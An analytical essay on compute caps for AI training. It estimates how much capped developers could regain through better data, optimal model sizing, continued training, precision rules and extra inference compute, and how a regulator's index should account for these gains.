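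Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than they used to, a practice known as overtraining. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the shift to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made inference a large part of a model's cost. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the same size of Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

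Ruiloba Portilla measured the trend across models by dividing each model's parameter count by the count the Chinchilla rule recommends for its compute. The fitted ratio falls to 0.58 times its value each year, halving about every 15 months. The comparison holds compute fixed, so fewer parameters mean more training tokens, and tokens per parameter roughly triple each year.

There are two reasons to treat the 0.58 with caution. The sample contains only models whose parameters and training tokens are known, so it probably overrepresents open models, many of them built to run on little compute. And for models that activate only part of the network for each token, Ruiloba Portilla counts only the active part. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time. The active count is the right one for estimating the compute needed to run a model, but what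 the model can learn probably depends on the total as well. Some of the apparent shrinkage may therefore come from the spread of these sparse models, and a developer couldn't recover any capability by reversing that part.

### What a return to the optimum is worth

Developers overtrain small models because the extra training FLOP reduces the compute needed for inference. A developer bound by a training cap has no extra training FLOP, but the law does not limit its inference. It can get a more capable model by training a larger one on less text, although that model costs more to run. An index based on current practice is calibrated to overtrained models, so it misses this improvement.

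The corrected formula gives an estimate of this gain. For a run of 10^24 FLOP split the way developers split it now, the gain is how much more compute that split would need to match the loss of the optimal model.

| Tokens per parameter in current practice | Model size at 10^24 FLOP | Gain, corrected coefficients | Gain, original coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29 billion | 1.6× | 1.1× |
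| 500 | 18 billion | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| 2,000 | 9 billion | 6.0× | 2.4× |

The right row depends on which runs the regulator used to build the index. Llama 3 70B took about 6×10^24 FLOP and belongs in the top row. The 8-billion-parameter version took about 7×10^23, just under the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and belongs in the bottom row. A regulator would naturally study runs close to the cap, but runs of that size now mostly produce small models meant to be cheap to run. Under a cap, they would produce developers' best models, and developers would split the compute differently.

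The gain is also larger when the index has a later base year. A model that started at the optimum and followed Ruiloba Portilla's trend would fall short of it by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after two, 2.5 after three and 4.7 after four. This drift would also lower the measured rate of algorithmic progress, because capability per training operation would rise more slowly than it could. A regulator who extrapolated that rate would underestimate what capped developers can do.

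The table may understate the gain for heavily overtrained models. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling across that range, so they found no support for the claim that a model below some critical size can never catch up. But it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios predict, so a very overtrained model is probably worse than they imply. Their refitted coefficients can't replace the standard ones, because their largest model had 6 billion parameters and extrapolating to 10^24 FLOP gives an optimum of only a few tokens per parameter, which no other evidence supports.

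A developer might also choose a model smaller than the optimum to make it cheaper to run, but this seems a weak reason to discount the gain at the cap. The optimal model there has 96 billion parameters, not many more than the 70 billion Meta chose for Llama 3 with no cap on its training compute. Sparse models are a stronger reason, because they use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula was fitted to models that use all of them.

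A figure of 2×, or 0.3 OOM, lies between the first two rows. The range is wide, from 1.1× to 6×, or about 0.05 to 0.8 OOM. The top of the range is below 1.2 OOM of training compute, the value of the largest departure from the Chinchilla rule listed in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.

Unlike the gain from data, this gain happens only once, because a developer who has reached the optimal ratio of model size to training length can't improve on it. The industry already made a similar adjustment when it abandoned GPT-3's proportions, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gain at 3.7×. The regulator can also avoid most of the error in advance by defining the reference recipe at about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever developers are doing at the time. That doesn't work for the other inputs, since nobody knows the best possible training data.

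### Repeated passes, slower runs and continued training

For a model of a given size, training on more tokens always takes more FLOP. A capped developer can therefore make up for its missing FLOP by training for longer only if "longer" means something other than more tokens.

Longer training could mean more passes over the same good text. A second pass uses as much counted compute as the first and teaches the model slightly less, as DatologyAI's experiment with 10 billion repeated tokens showed. Repetition therefore improves capability per counted operation only when the model learns more from rereading good text than from reading worse text for the first time. Apple's results suggest keeping about two-thirds of the public web's 15 trillion tokens for a run at the cap, which leaves some 10 trillion and no reason to repeat any. A developer that kept only the best 3%, or 450 billion tokens,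 would need nearly four passes to fill an optimal run.

Returning to the Chinchilla optimum makes repeating text even less useful, because a run at the cap then needs about a tenth of the text it would need at 2,000 tokens per parameter. Repeated passes may still help in specialised fields with little text, but the 2× for better data already includes any gain there.

"Longer" training could also mean more calendar time on fewer chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Eight chips would take two weeks to perform the same number of operations and would produce the same model. A developer might train slowly because it can use older chips or avoid buying new ones, but it gets no more capability from each operation, and it gets its model later. If it spends the savings on data or inference, the gain belongs under those inputs.

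Continued training of an earlier model is different because it can raise capability a great deal per counted operation. If a developer starts from a model that took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, as DeepSeek-R1's developer did, and adds 10^23 FLOP, the count for the new run includes only about a fortieth of the total compute. The draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP covers this case because it applies to any training of a model that predates the agreement, whatever the method.

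Used for ordinary pre-training, that allowance adds very little. For Llama 3 70B it would cover about 240 billion more tokens, on top of 15 trillion. The allowance matters because it lets developers adapt a strong old model to new purposes, and that gain is part of post-training. The old models' head start also shrinks over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, new models trained at the cap would catch up with a model trained with 4×10^24 FLOP in about 15 months, and with one trained with 10^26 FLOP in a little over four years. Continued improvements to the old models would delay this.

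An analyst should keep this head start separate from substitution bias, because it comes from compute developers used before the cap existed. But the compute count has to be cumulative. The draft sets its limits per run, and its articles on definitions and training do not specify whether successive runs on one model count toward a single total. If they didn't, a developer could openly train a new model to the cap and then apply for one post-training run of 10^23 FLOP after another. Ten of them would double the model's total compute without any run exceeding its limit. Inspectors could refuse approval, but it would be simpler to add up every operation that went into a model, including those used to train the model it started from.

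### Low-precision arithmetic

Much AI training has used 16-bit numbers, and developers have been moving to 8-bit ones. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact, but a chip can process more of them a second. The Nvidia A100, for example, performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If the rounding does little harm, a developer can train the same model in half the time.

That complicates counting operations, because an 8-bit operation is only about half as much work for the chip as a 16-bit one. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. If the conversion follows the number of bits, as it does when the draft rates the speed of chips, this is equivalent to 5×10^23 16-bit operations.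 The total of 10^24 is higher, so the draft counts that number, and the run uses up the whole cap.

Under a rule that counted only 16-bit equivalents, a developer could legally perform 2×10^24 operations in 8-bit, a gain of up to 2× (0.3 OOM). Training in 4-bit could give a gain of up to 4×. Under a rule that counted only total operations, a developer could use 32-bit numbers without penalty. The draft instead counts 10^24 operations in 32-bit as 2×10^24, which is over the limit.

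So in the draft, low precision adds nothing to the bias and saves the developer only chip time. At full speed, an A100 takes about 890,000 hours to do 10^24 operations in 16-bit and 445,000 in 8-bit. At the $1.50 an hour that Sardana and colleagues use, the saving is about $670,000, which is very little for a company that had planned a run a hundred times larger.

The rule may even push developers back towards 16 bits, because an 8-bit operation counts as much towards the cap as a 16-bit one but is less precise. A developer limited by the cap rather than by money would choose 16 bits wherever it improves the model at all. If the index takes its efficiency multiplier from 8-bit runs, it also misses this gain. Nobody has measured the gain at this scale, but it is probably close to zero, because developers would not have adopted 8-bit training if it made their models much less capable.

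## Estimating what inference compute is worth in training compute

The count of training operations stops when training ends, but a developer can then use as much compute as it likes on each question. On some kinds of question, a small model that reasons at length does as well as a larger one that answers quickly. The analyst needs to know how much extra inference replaces a given amount of training, and when more inference stops helping.

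### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, using about two operations per parameter. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it gets very few of these runs. If it writes out its working first, each token of working adds a run, later runs can build on earlier results, and the model can go back when a step turns out to be wrong. This takes very little compute compared with training. A model of 96 billion parameters, the best size for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, uses about 2×10^11 operations per token. An H100 at full speed would produce 10,000 tokens of working in two seconds, or in a few minutes at the 1% of capacity that Sardana and colleagues assume for generating text.

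A developer can also let the model try many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, that chance is 40% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The method requires a way to recognise the right answer, so it best suits code and formal proofs, which can often be checked automatically.

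Gains on a real set of problems are smaller, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest. Its average success rate is again 5%, but it solves 33% of the problems with ten attempts at each and 50% with a hundred, which is the most it can solve with any number of attempts.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al., 2026) reports that planning for repeated attempts also changes which model is worth training. Every model had the same training compute and the same inference compute per question, so a model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts while one with 901 million could make only one. On simple reasoning problems, the small model solved 57.9% and the large one 18.4%, and small models trained for longer did best on all eight tasks. A capped developer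 with a tight inference budget would therefore want a smaller model than it would choose based on training compute alone, and could not get the full gain from both model size and repeated attempts. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scoring assumed that answers could be checked perfectly.

### The curve of equal capability

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that reach a given score form a curve like a rounded L. In the middle of the curve, a developer can use less training compute and still reach the same score by using more inference compute.

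Training and inference compute can't replace each other at the ends of an equal-capability curve. Below some amount of training, the model is too weak to benefit from more attempts or longer reasoning, so the curve is vertical. At the other end the curve is flat, because even a very well-trained model has to run at least once to give an answer, and more training saves no further inference. The budget-100 model has curves of this kind when the elasticity is below 1. A cap pushes developers up the curve, toward less training and more inference, and the size of the bias depends on how long the section between the two ends is.

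Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, drew such curves from published data on language models and game-playing programs. They treated a stretch of the curve as usable if the marginal exchange rate was better than 6 to 1, and arrived at these rules of thumb:

| Kind of task | Extra inference (OOM) | Training saved (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or narrow skills | 1–2 | about 1 |
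| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

In every row, each OOM of inference replaces between half an OOM and one OOM of training. When checking answers takes little compute, the usable range is longer, but the rate hardly changes.

The evidence for the bottom row is weak. It comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs for competition problems. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, it had to guess which were best, and the trade reached its limit at about 1.45 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training. With unlimited submissions the score kept rising. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and they reported low confidence in the larger figure. Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, reached a plateau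 even when any correct attempt counted.

The exchange rate can also change as capability rises. In the board game Hex, weak programs needed a bit more than 1.6 OOM of extra search to save 1 OOM of training. Near perfect play, 1.1 OOM of search saved 1.6 OOM of training, and at perfect play no further tradeoff was possible. Savings from different techniques can add up, as they did in Hex, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected most combinations to save no more than 2 to 3 OOM because many techniques work in the same way.

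These estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to fit a curve for written-out reasoning, which has since become the main use of extra inference. The models of 2023 also used little inference per question, so most of the usable range for adding more was still available. Today's models already use part of that range.

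### Test results from 2026

Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in recent models. He matched test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four tests cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and repeated the analysis for separate bands of training compute.

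To reach 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He reports this gap as 1.4 OOM, but the ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 OOM. With this correction, each OOM of tokens is worth about 0.86 OOM of training compute instead of 0.7, so inference replaces training slightly better than he reports. On the long-document test, one OOM of extra tokens also made up for roughly one OOM of training compute.

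Even the corrected figure is approximate. Each band of training compute is half an OOM wide, so the two groups of models could differ by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. A count of tokens also overstates the compute the smaller model needs. Ord notes in his essay for Forethought that ten times the training compute normally comes with about three times the parameters, so each token takes about three times as much compute. On that basis, 14 times the tokens from the smaller model takes only about 4.6 times the operations, or 0.7 OOM.

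Ruiloba Portilla's main finding is that, in every half-year of releases, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. In most periods, the model that wrote the most did not score highest. The number of tokens at the peak has generally grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. But his curves compare different models, so a plateau means that the models that wrote the most were not the best ones. It doesn't show how a single model would score with a larger budget. He also leaves repeated attempts with a filter to future work, and those are why the bottom row of the 2023 estimates is so large.

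A cleaner comparison comes from two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9×10^24 FLOP, nine times as much as the 5.5×10^23 for gpt-oss-20b. The Scher draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit only the smaller model. Both models have settings for how long they reason. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of more tokens varied widely by test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each gain is estimated from only two settings, so the ratios are rough.

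In his post, he draws two incompatible conclusions from this. In the summary, he writes that smaller models benefit more from extra tokens on easier tasks. In the later section on policy, he writes that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks". Only the summary fits his data. On the hard tests, the smaller model gained little from extra tokens, so inference was a poor replacement for training. Suppose the larger model leads by 10 points. If the smaller model gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, it catches up with 100 times the tokens. If it gains 1 point, it needs ten billion times as many. Inference may still be most useful to a strong model on hard tasks, which is probably how the two claims got mixed up.

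### Ord's argument and the plateau

Ord's essay contains the best-known argument that inference undermines training thresholds. His rule of thumb is that every order of magnitude of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6×10^26, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. That is far above the EU's threshold. A developer could reserve the extra inference for a few important tasks.

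Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful because the rule applies only to the usable middle of the curve, and four OOM is well past the end of that range for most tasks. Going by the 2023 estimates, only tasks whose answers are easy to check allow anything close to four OOM.

Ord concedes much of it. He writes that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference can't exceed, and that a model at the level of GPT-4 couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from 2026, he adds that inference gains are partly limited to abilities that are easy to verify. But he expects developers to keep pushing the plateau back. His example is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles and was still improving, though some of the improvement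 came from differences in training. Ruiloba Portilla concedes that useful token budgets are growing and that thresholds should allow for a jump in capability from inference.

Tests with much larger budgets suggest that scores can keep rising past many published plateaus. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance. Each model could submit up to 999 answers, and a summary replaced its older notes when it ran out of room. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on research-level mathematics, terminal tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, but levelled off early on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

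In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the longest tasks that the strongest models complete 80% of the time. These would take a skilled person about 2 hours when the models have a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when they have 50 million. No model finished a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

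These results weaken the reply from saturation for any task where a model can try something and see whether it worked. They are less persuasive for exam questions. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submitted answer was right, which helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback.

Neither study measures how inference trades against training compute, but both find that newer models gain more from a large inference budget than older ones. This supports Ruiloba Portilla's view that the benefit of inference depends on the model. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a regulator who measures progress with small budgets will underestimate the index's yearly multiplier.

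The remaining disagreement is about what sets the plateau. If it depends on training compute, a cap also limits what inference can add, but if it depends on post-training methods, capped developers can keep moving it to higher levels of inference compute.

### Why the ability to reason comes from post-training

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and little of that text shows a person working through a problem for thousands of words. A model that has only been pre-trained will write a long answer if asked, but the extra length soon stops helping. Developers fix this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. Over many rounds, the model learns to check its steps and try another approach when one fails.

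Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20%. Across several models and tests, the central estimate of this compute-equivalent gain was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no gain, including one on guessing where a photo was taken.

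That 10× gain comes from training and inference combined. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with extended reasoning off, and 10 to 20 times more than that with it on. So a gain of 1 OOM in training compute came with 1.3 to 1.8 OOM of extra tokens, which agrees fairly well with the rules of thumb from 2023.

Sources disagree on how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer reasoning. Epoch AI splits it about evenly. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the same two Claude models at equal token counts and finds that training alone added little. In his reading, its main effect was to let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because Epoch AI credits training with the gain from the extra tokens that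 the new model writes with extended reasoning off.

Ord then compares the gains from scaling reinforcement learning with those from scaling inference. On a chart OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more inference raised the score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that reinforcement learning must be scaled by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about three times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that this estimate is based on a few points read from a chart, and that better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since.

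At Ord's rates, a capped developer would soon stop gaining from moving compute to reinforcement learning. Suppose it uses 10^23 of its 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, then raises that to 5×10^23. Five times more reinforcement learning is worth about 2.2 times more inference, or 0.24 OOM of training. But pre-training falls from 9×10^23 to 5×10^23, a loss of 0.26 OOM, so the developer gains nothing. If the method became twice as efficient, the same shift would raise capability. So both answers to the plateau question are partly right, because the cap limits how much reinforcement learning a developer can do but not how good its methods become.

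Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for o1, one of the first reasoning models, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, which would be around 10^23 FLOP for a model pre-trained with 10^25. The Scher draft allows at most 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, so a developer could probably give an old model the kind of reasoning training o1 had, but not the tenfold larger amount that Ord assumes for o3.

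### How quickly inference gets cheaper

A developer's inference budget depends on price, which has been falling fast. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December at nearly three times the price per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price of a fixed result generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, well below the 73× that Ruiloba Portilla measured on a composite of tests. At 10× a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

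Some of that decline might not continue under a cap. It comes from better chips and software, but also from distilling large models into small ones, and capped developers would have no new large models to distil. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and that very small models may never handle complex tasks however they are trained.

The supply of inference is growing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. It also lists a May estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so a developer that spent 100 times the tokens on one task would have to turn other customers away.

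But a cap would free up chips. A developer that had planned a run of 10^26 FLOP and could use only 10^24 would have 9.9×10^25 FLOP to spare. If its chips are fifty times less efficient at generating text than at training, as Sardana and colleagues assume, it could still use that compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens with a 96-billion-parameter model, enough for a million tasks at 10 million tokens each. The developer couldn't serve the whole public with that, but it could put a great deal of inference into its own research or a few valuable contracts.

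### Reporting the gain by task and budget

A single multiplier for inference would be misleading, since the gain runs from nothing to several OOM. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute, along with the rules of the test. For the index, the analyst can turn such a curve into compute-equivalent gains:

1. Fix a base-year budget, such as 100,000 tokens per task, and measure reference models of several sizes at that budget.
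2. Give the capped model the base-year budget, then 10 and 100 times as much.
3. Convert each score into a gain with the reference models' curve, as for training data.
4. Repeat this for each type of task, and record whether the score was still rising at the largest budget and whether the testers told the model when it was right.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% with 100,000 inference tokens and 52% with a million. If a reference model needs 6×10^24 training FLOP to score 52% with 100,000 tokens, the extra inference is worth a 6× increase in training compute. The larger model would probably score higher still with a million tokens, so the two models aren't equivalent. The index should still include this 6× gain, because it assumes that inference stays at its base-year level.

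If developers were already using reasoning training in the base year, the reference models must have had it too. Otherwise the analyst would count Epoch AI's 10× twice, because the index already includes it.

Until someone runs such tests at 10^24 FLOP, we can build a provisional table from the 2023 exchange rates by assuming that the gain rises linearly in orders of magnitude (OOM) until the usable range ends.

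| Kind of task | Gain at 10× inference (OOM) | Gain at 100× (OOM) | Where the gain stops (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts, judging style | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Most other language tasks | 0.5–1.0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Reasoning in sequence | 0.7–1.0 | 1.3–2.0 | about 2 |
| Answers that are cheap to check | 0.5–0.8 | 1.0–1.6 | 3–4, with low confidence |

A tenfold increase in inference compute seems a fair assumption for ordinary use of a capped model, since current models already use part of the available range and customers won't wait or pay for much more. The two middle rows and Ord's rule all put the value of that increase near 0.7 OOM of training compute, or 5×. The estimate should range from 0 to 2 OOM, depending on the task and how much more the developer is willing to spend.

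Some of the abilities a regulator fears most lie outside that range. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking and chip design as economically important tasks where a program might check answers using little compute, and scores on AISI's hacking tests were still rising at budgets of tens of millions of tokens. A regulator concerned mainly with cyberattacks should use the bottom row and assume that an attacker with one valuable target will pay for far more than ten times the usual inference.

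## Adding the gains and checking the total

Suppose a developer trains a model at the 10^24 FLOP cap in the Scher draft, one year after the index's base year. The regulator credits it with a threefold efficiency gain and records its effective compute as 3×10^24 FLOP. The developer has also made three changes to its recipe: better data, worth about 2×; a larger model trained on less text, worth another 2×; and sixteen times as many generated tokens per question, worth about 10× on graduate-level science questions like those in GPQA.

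If the three gains multiply, the total is 40×, and the model performs like a reference model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. If only the largest gain counts, the total is 10×, equivalent to 3×10^25 FLOP. The bias on these questions is therefore between 1.0 and 1.6 orders of magnitude.

The product assumes that each change is worth the same whether or not the developer makes the others. The lower figure assumes complete overlap, so the smaller changes add nothing once the largest is in place. Partial overlap is more likely. For example, training text full of worked solutions may prevent some of the mistakes that longer reasoning would have caught. Neither figure is a strict limit. Newer models gain more from large inference budgets than older ones, so a better training recipe might make inference worth more than 10×, and the joint gain could exceed the product.

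The bias is much smaller where extra inference does not help, and potentially much larger where a program can check the answers:

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Largest gain only (OOM) | All gains multiplied (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts, judging style | any amount | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 16× | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Answers that are cheap to check | 1,000× | 1.5–2.4 | 2.1–3.0 |

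The last row extends the 2023 exchange rates between inference and training, and deserves little confidence.

The budget-100 model sets a ceiling on the total, because substitution on an unchanged budget can't recover more than the cap removed. A developer that had planned a 10^26 FLOP run loses 2 OOM, so a bias of 1.6 OOM is possible. A developer that had planned 3×10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek did for V3, loses only 0.5 OOM. It could still gain 1.0 OOM on science questions, because the ceiling applies only to what the developer was maximising before the cap, and few customers would have paid for the sixteen times as many tokens that this gain requires.

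### A larger model makes each token more expensive

The 40× total includes two gains that conflict with each other. A 2× gain from model size corresponds to moving from about 24 billion parameters to the optimal 96 billion, which quadruples the operations per token. Generating 16 times as many tokens with the larger model therefore takes 64 times the inference compute.

A developer willing to use only 16 times the compute would get four times the tokens from the larger model, worth about 3.3× on science questions. Better data and the larger size bring the total to about 13×. With the smaller model, the developer would get 16 times the tokens, for a total of 2 × 10 = 20×, or 1.3 OOM. The developer therefore does better with the smaller model on this budget, which agrees with the finding by Roberts and colleagues that small models suit repeated attempts.

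### Gains that the analyst can count twice

Some of the gain from data may already be in the index. The regulator's threefold multiplier comes from the historical trend in efficiency, and several recent analyses attribute much of that trend to better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most measured software progress comes from improvements in data quality. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this was true of 2022–2024 in particular, and reports signs that new architectures and training methods have contributed more since.

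Estimates of data's share vary widely. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most historical web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency. On a log scale, that is about 11% of the 22,000× total gain since 2012. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and call their figure highly uncertain. A threefold yearly gain would include 1.1× from data if data's share were 11%, and 1.7× if it were half. If it were half, a developer's 2× from data would add only about 1.2× to what the regulator had already credited, and the 40× would fall to 23×.

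The overlap depends on what the 2× is measured against. Apple's 2.1× is relative to a 2024 dataset. If the index has a base year of 2024 and other developers adopt selection methods like Apple's in 2025, the 2025 multiplier will include some of that gain. The analyst can avoid this overlap by measuring the data gain against the best data in general use in the year the multiplier describes.

A similar overlap arises with inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three similar estimates of yearly progress, with halving times of 6 to 8 months, and argues that they measure different things. Two measure training efficiency, while the third measures the efficiency of running models, and the essay attributes most of that third improvement to distillation. If a regulator took its multiplier from the falling cost of running models and then added the extra tokens that developers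 can afford as a result, it would count the same improvement twice.

The gain from synthetic data can also be counted twice, because developers use inference to make the data. The gain already appears as better training data, and the analyst would count it again by adding the chip-hours spent generating the data to the developer's inference budget and converting them into training compute. The inference budget should therefore include only inference on users' questions.

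*sGPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports training compute separately from the compute its method uses beforehand. The method runs the model over the problems once before training to make the training more efficient. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this pass took 1.6×10^18 FLOP and the training took 7.3×10^18, while a standard method needed 22.3×10^18 and reached slightly lower accuracy. Training compute fell by a factor of 3.1, and total compute, including the pass, fell by a factor of 2.5. Under a cap that counts only training, the gain to include is 3.1×. The preliminary pass helps produce that gain, so it does not count as a further one.

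### Testing all the changes together

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by testing all the changes together. The analyst trains a model with the full recipe a capped developer would use, tests it with the inference budget that developer would allow, and measures the compute-equivalent gain over the reference recipe. This gain is the total bias, with every overlap already included.

A few extra runs show where the overlaps are. Suppose the analyst trains one model on the reference recipe and one with new data and a new model size, then tests each with ordinary and with sixteenfold inference. These compute-equivalent gains are invented:

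| | Base-year inference | 16× inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference training recipe | 1× | 10× |
| New data and model size | 4× | 25× |

Multiplying the separate gains gives 40×, but the two changes together give 25×. Making the changes one after another always gives a total of 25×, but the credit for each depends on the order. If the training changes come first, they account for 4× and inference for 6.25×. If inference comes first, it accounts for 10× and the training changes for 2.5×.

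Developers already run experiments of this kind on parts of the recipe. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, combines model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data seems to account for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, though Patel and Han, who ran the experiment, call that reading naive. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex, describes a sequence of changes to the data, then the architecture, then the training settings. Yandex trained a new model on 2 trillion tokens at every step. Each model had about 3 billion active parameters, so each run took roughly 3.6×10^22 FLOP, less than 4% of the cap.

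Yandex found that its data augmentation methods worked in short additional training runs but needed substantial revision before they helped in a full run, which suggests that the experiment should use compute as close to the cap as possible. Yandex also found that prediction error on held-out text was a poor guide to how models ranked on benchmarks, so the analyst should probably compare scores on tests of the abilities that worry the regulator.

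Choosing the scale is hard because some reference models have to be much larger than the test model. To read off a gain of 40× without extrapolating, the analyst needs a reference model with 40 times the test model's compute. If the test model takes 2×10^22 FLOP, that reference model takes 8×10^23, just under the cap. Four reference models, at 2, 6, 20 and 80 times 10^22, would take about 10^24 FLOP together, as much as one run at the cap. But the test model would then use only a fiftieth of the compute of the models the regulator cares about. A regulator could permit a few larger reference runs under supervision, or accept some extrapolation.

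Small differences in setup can also look like overlaps. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), removing a component from a model seemed to change how much the model gained from better data. Both versions used the same random seed, but 53 of the 140 sets of parameters they shared had started from different values. Once the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimated interaction went from −0.69 to +0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

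### Measuring at the old mix and at the new one

The table's invented numbers give two estimates of the total gain. At the old mix of inputs, the training changes are worth 4× and inference 10×, for a total of 40×. At the new mix, each change is worth less because the other is already in place. The training changes are worth 2.5× and inference 6.25×, for a total of about 16×. The geometric mean of the two totals is 25×, which always matches the joint result exactly when there are two changes. The Fisher index is likewise the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes.

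Nearly all the published gains were estimated at the old mix of inputs. Researchers testing better data usually leave everything else, including inference, at ordinary levels. Whether such estimates are too high depends on the elasticity of substitution.

We can see this in the budget-100 model. After a tenfold cap the developer has 95 units of the other inputs, X, where the index assumes 5, so it has 19 times as much. At the old mix, 1% more X raises output by 0.5%. An analyst who extrapolates from this estimates the gain at 19^0.5, or 4.4×, whatever the elasticity. At the new mix, 1% more X raises output by only 0.05% if the elasticity is 0.5, but by 0.81% if it is 2. Averaging the old and new percentages, as the Törnqvist index averages spending shares, comes much closer to the truth:

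| Elasticity of substitution | Bias estimated at the old mix (OOM) | At the new mix | With the average | True bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

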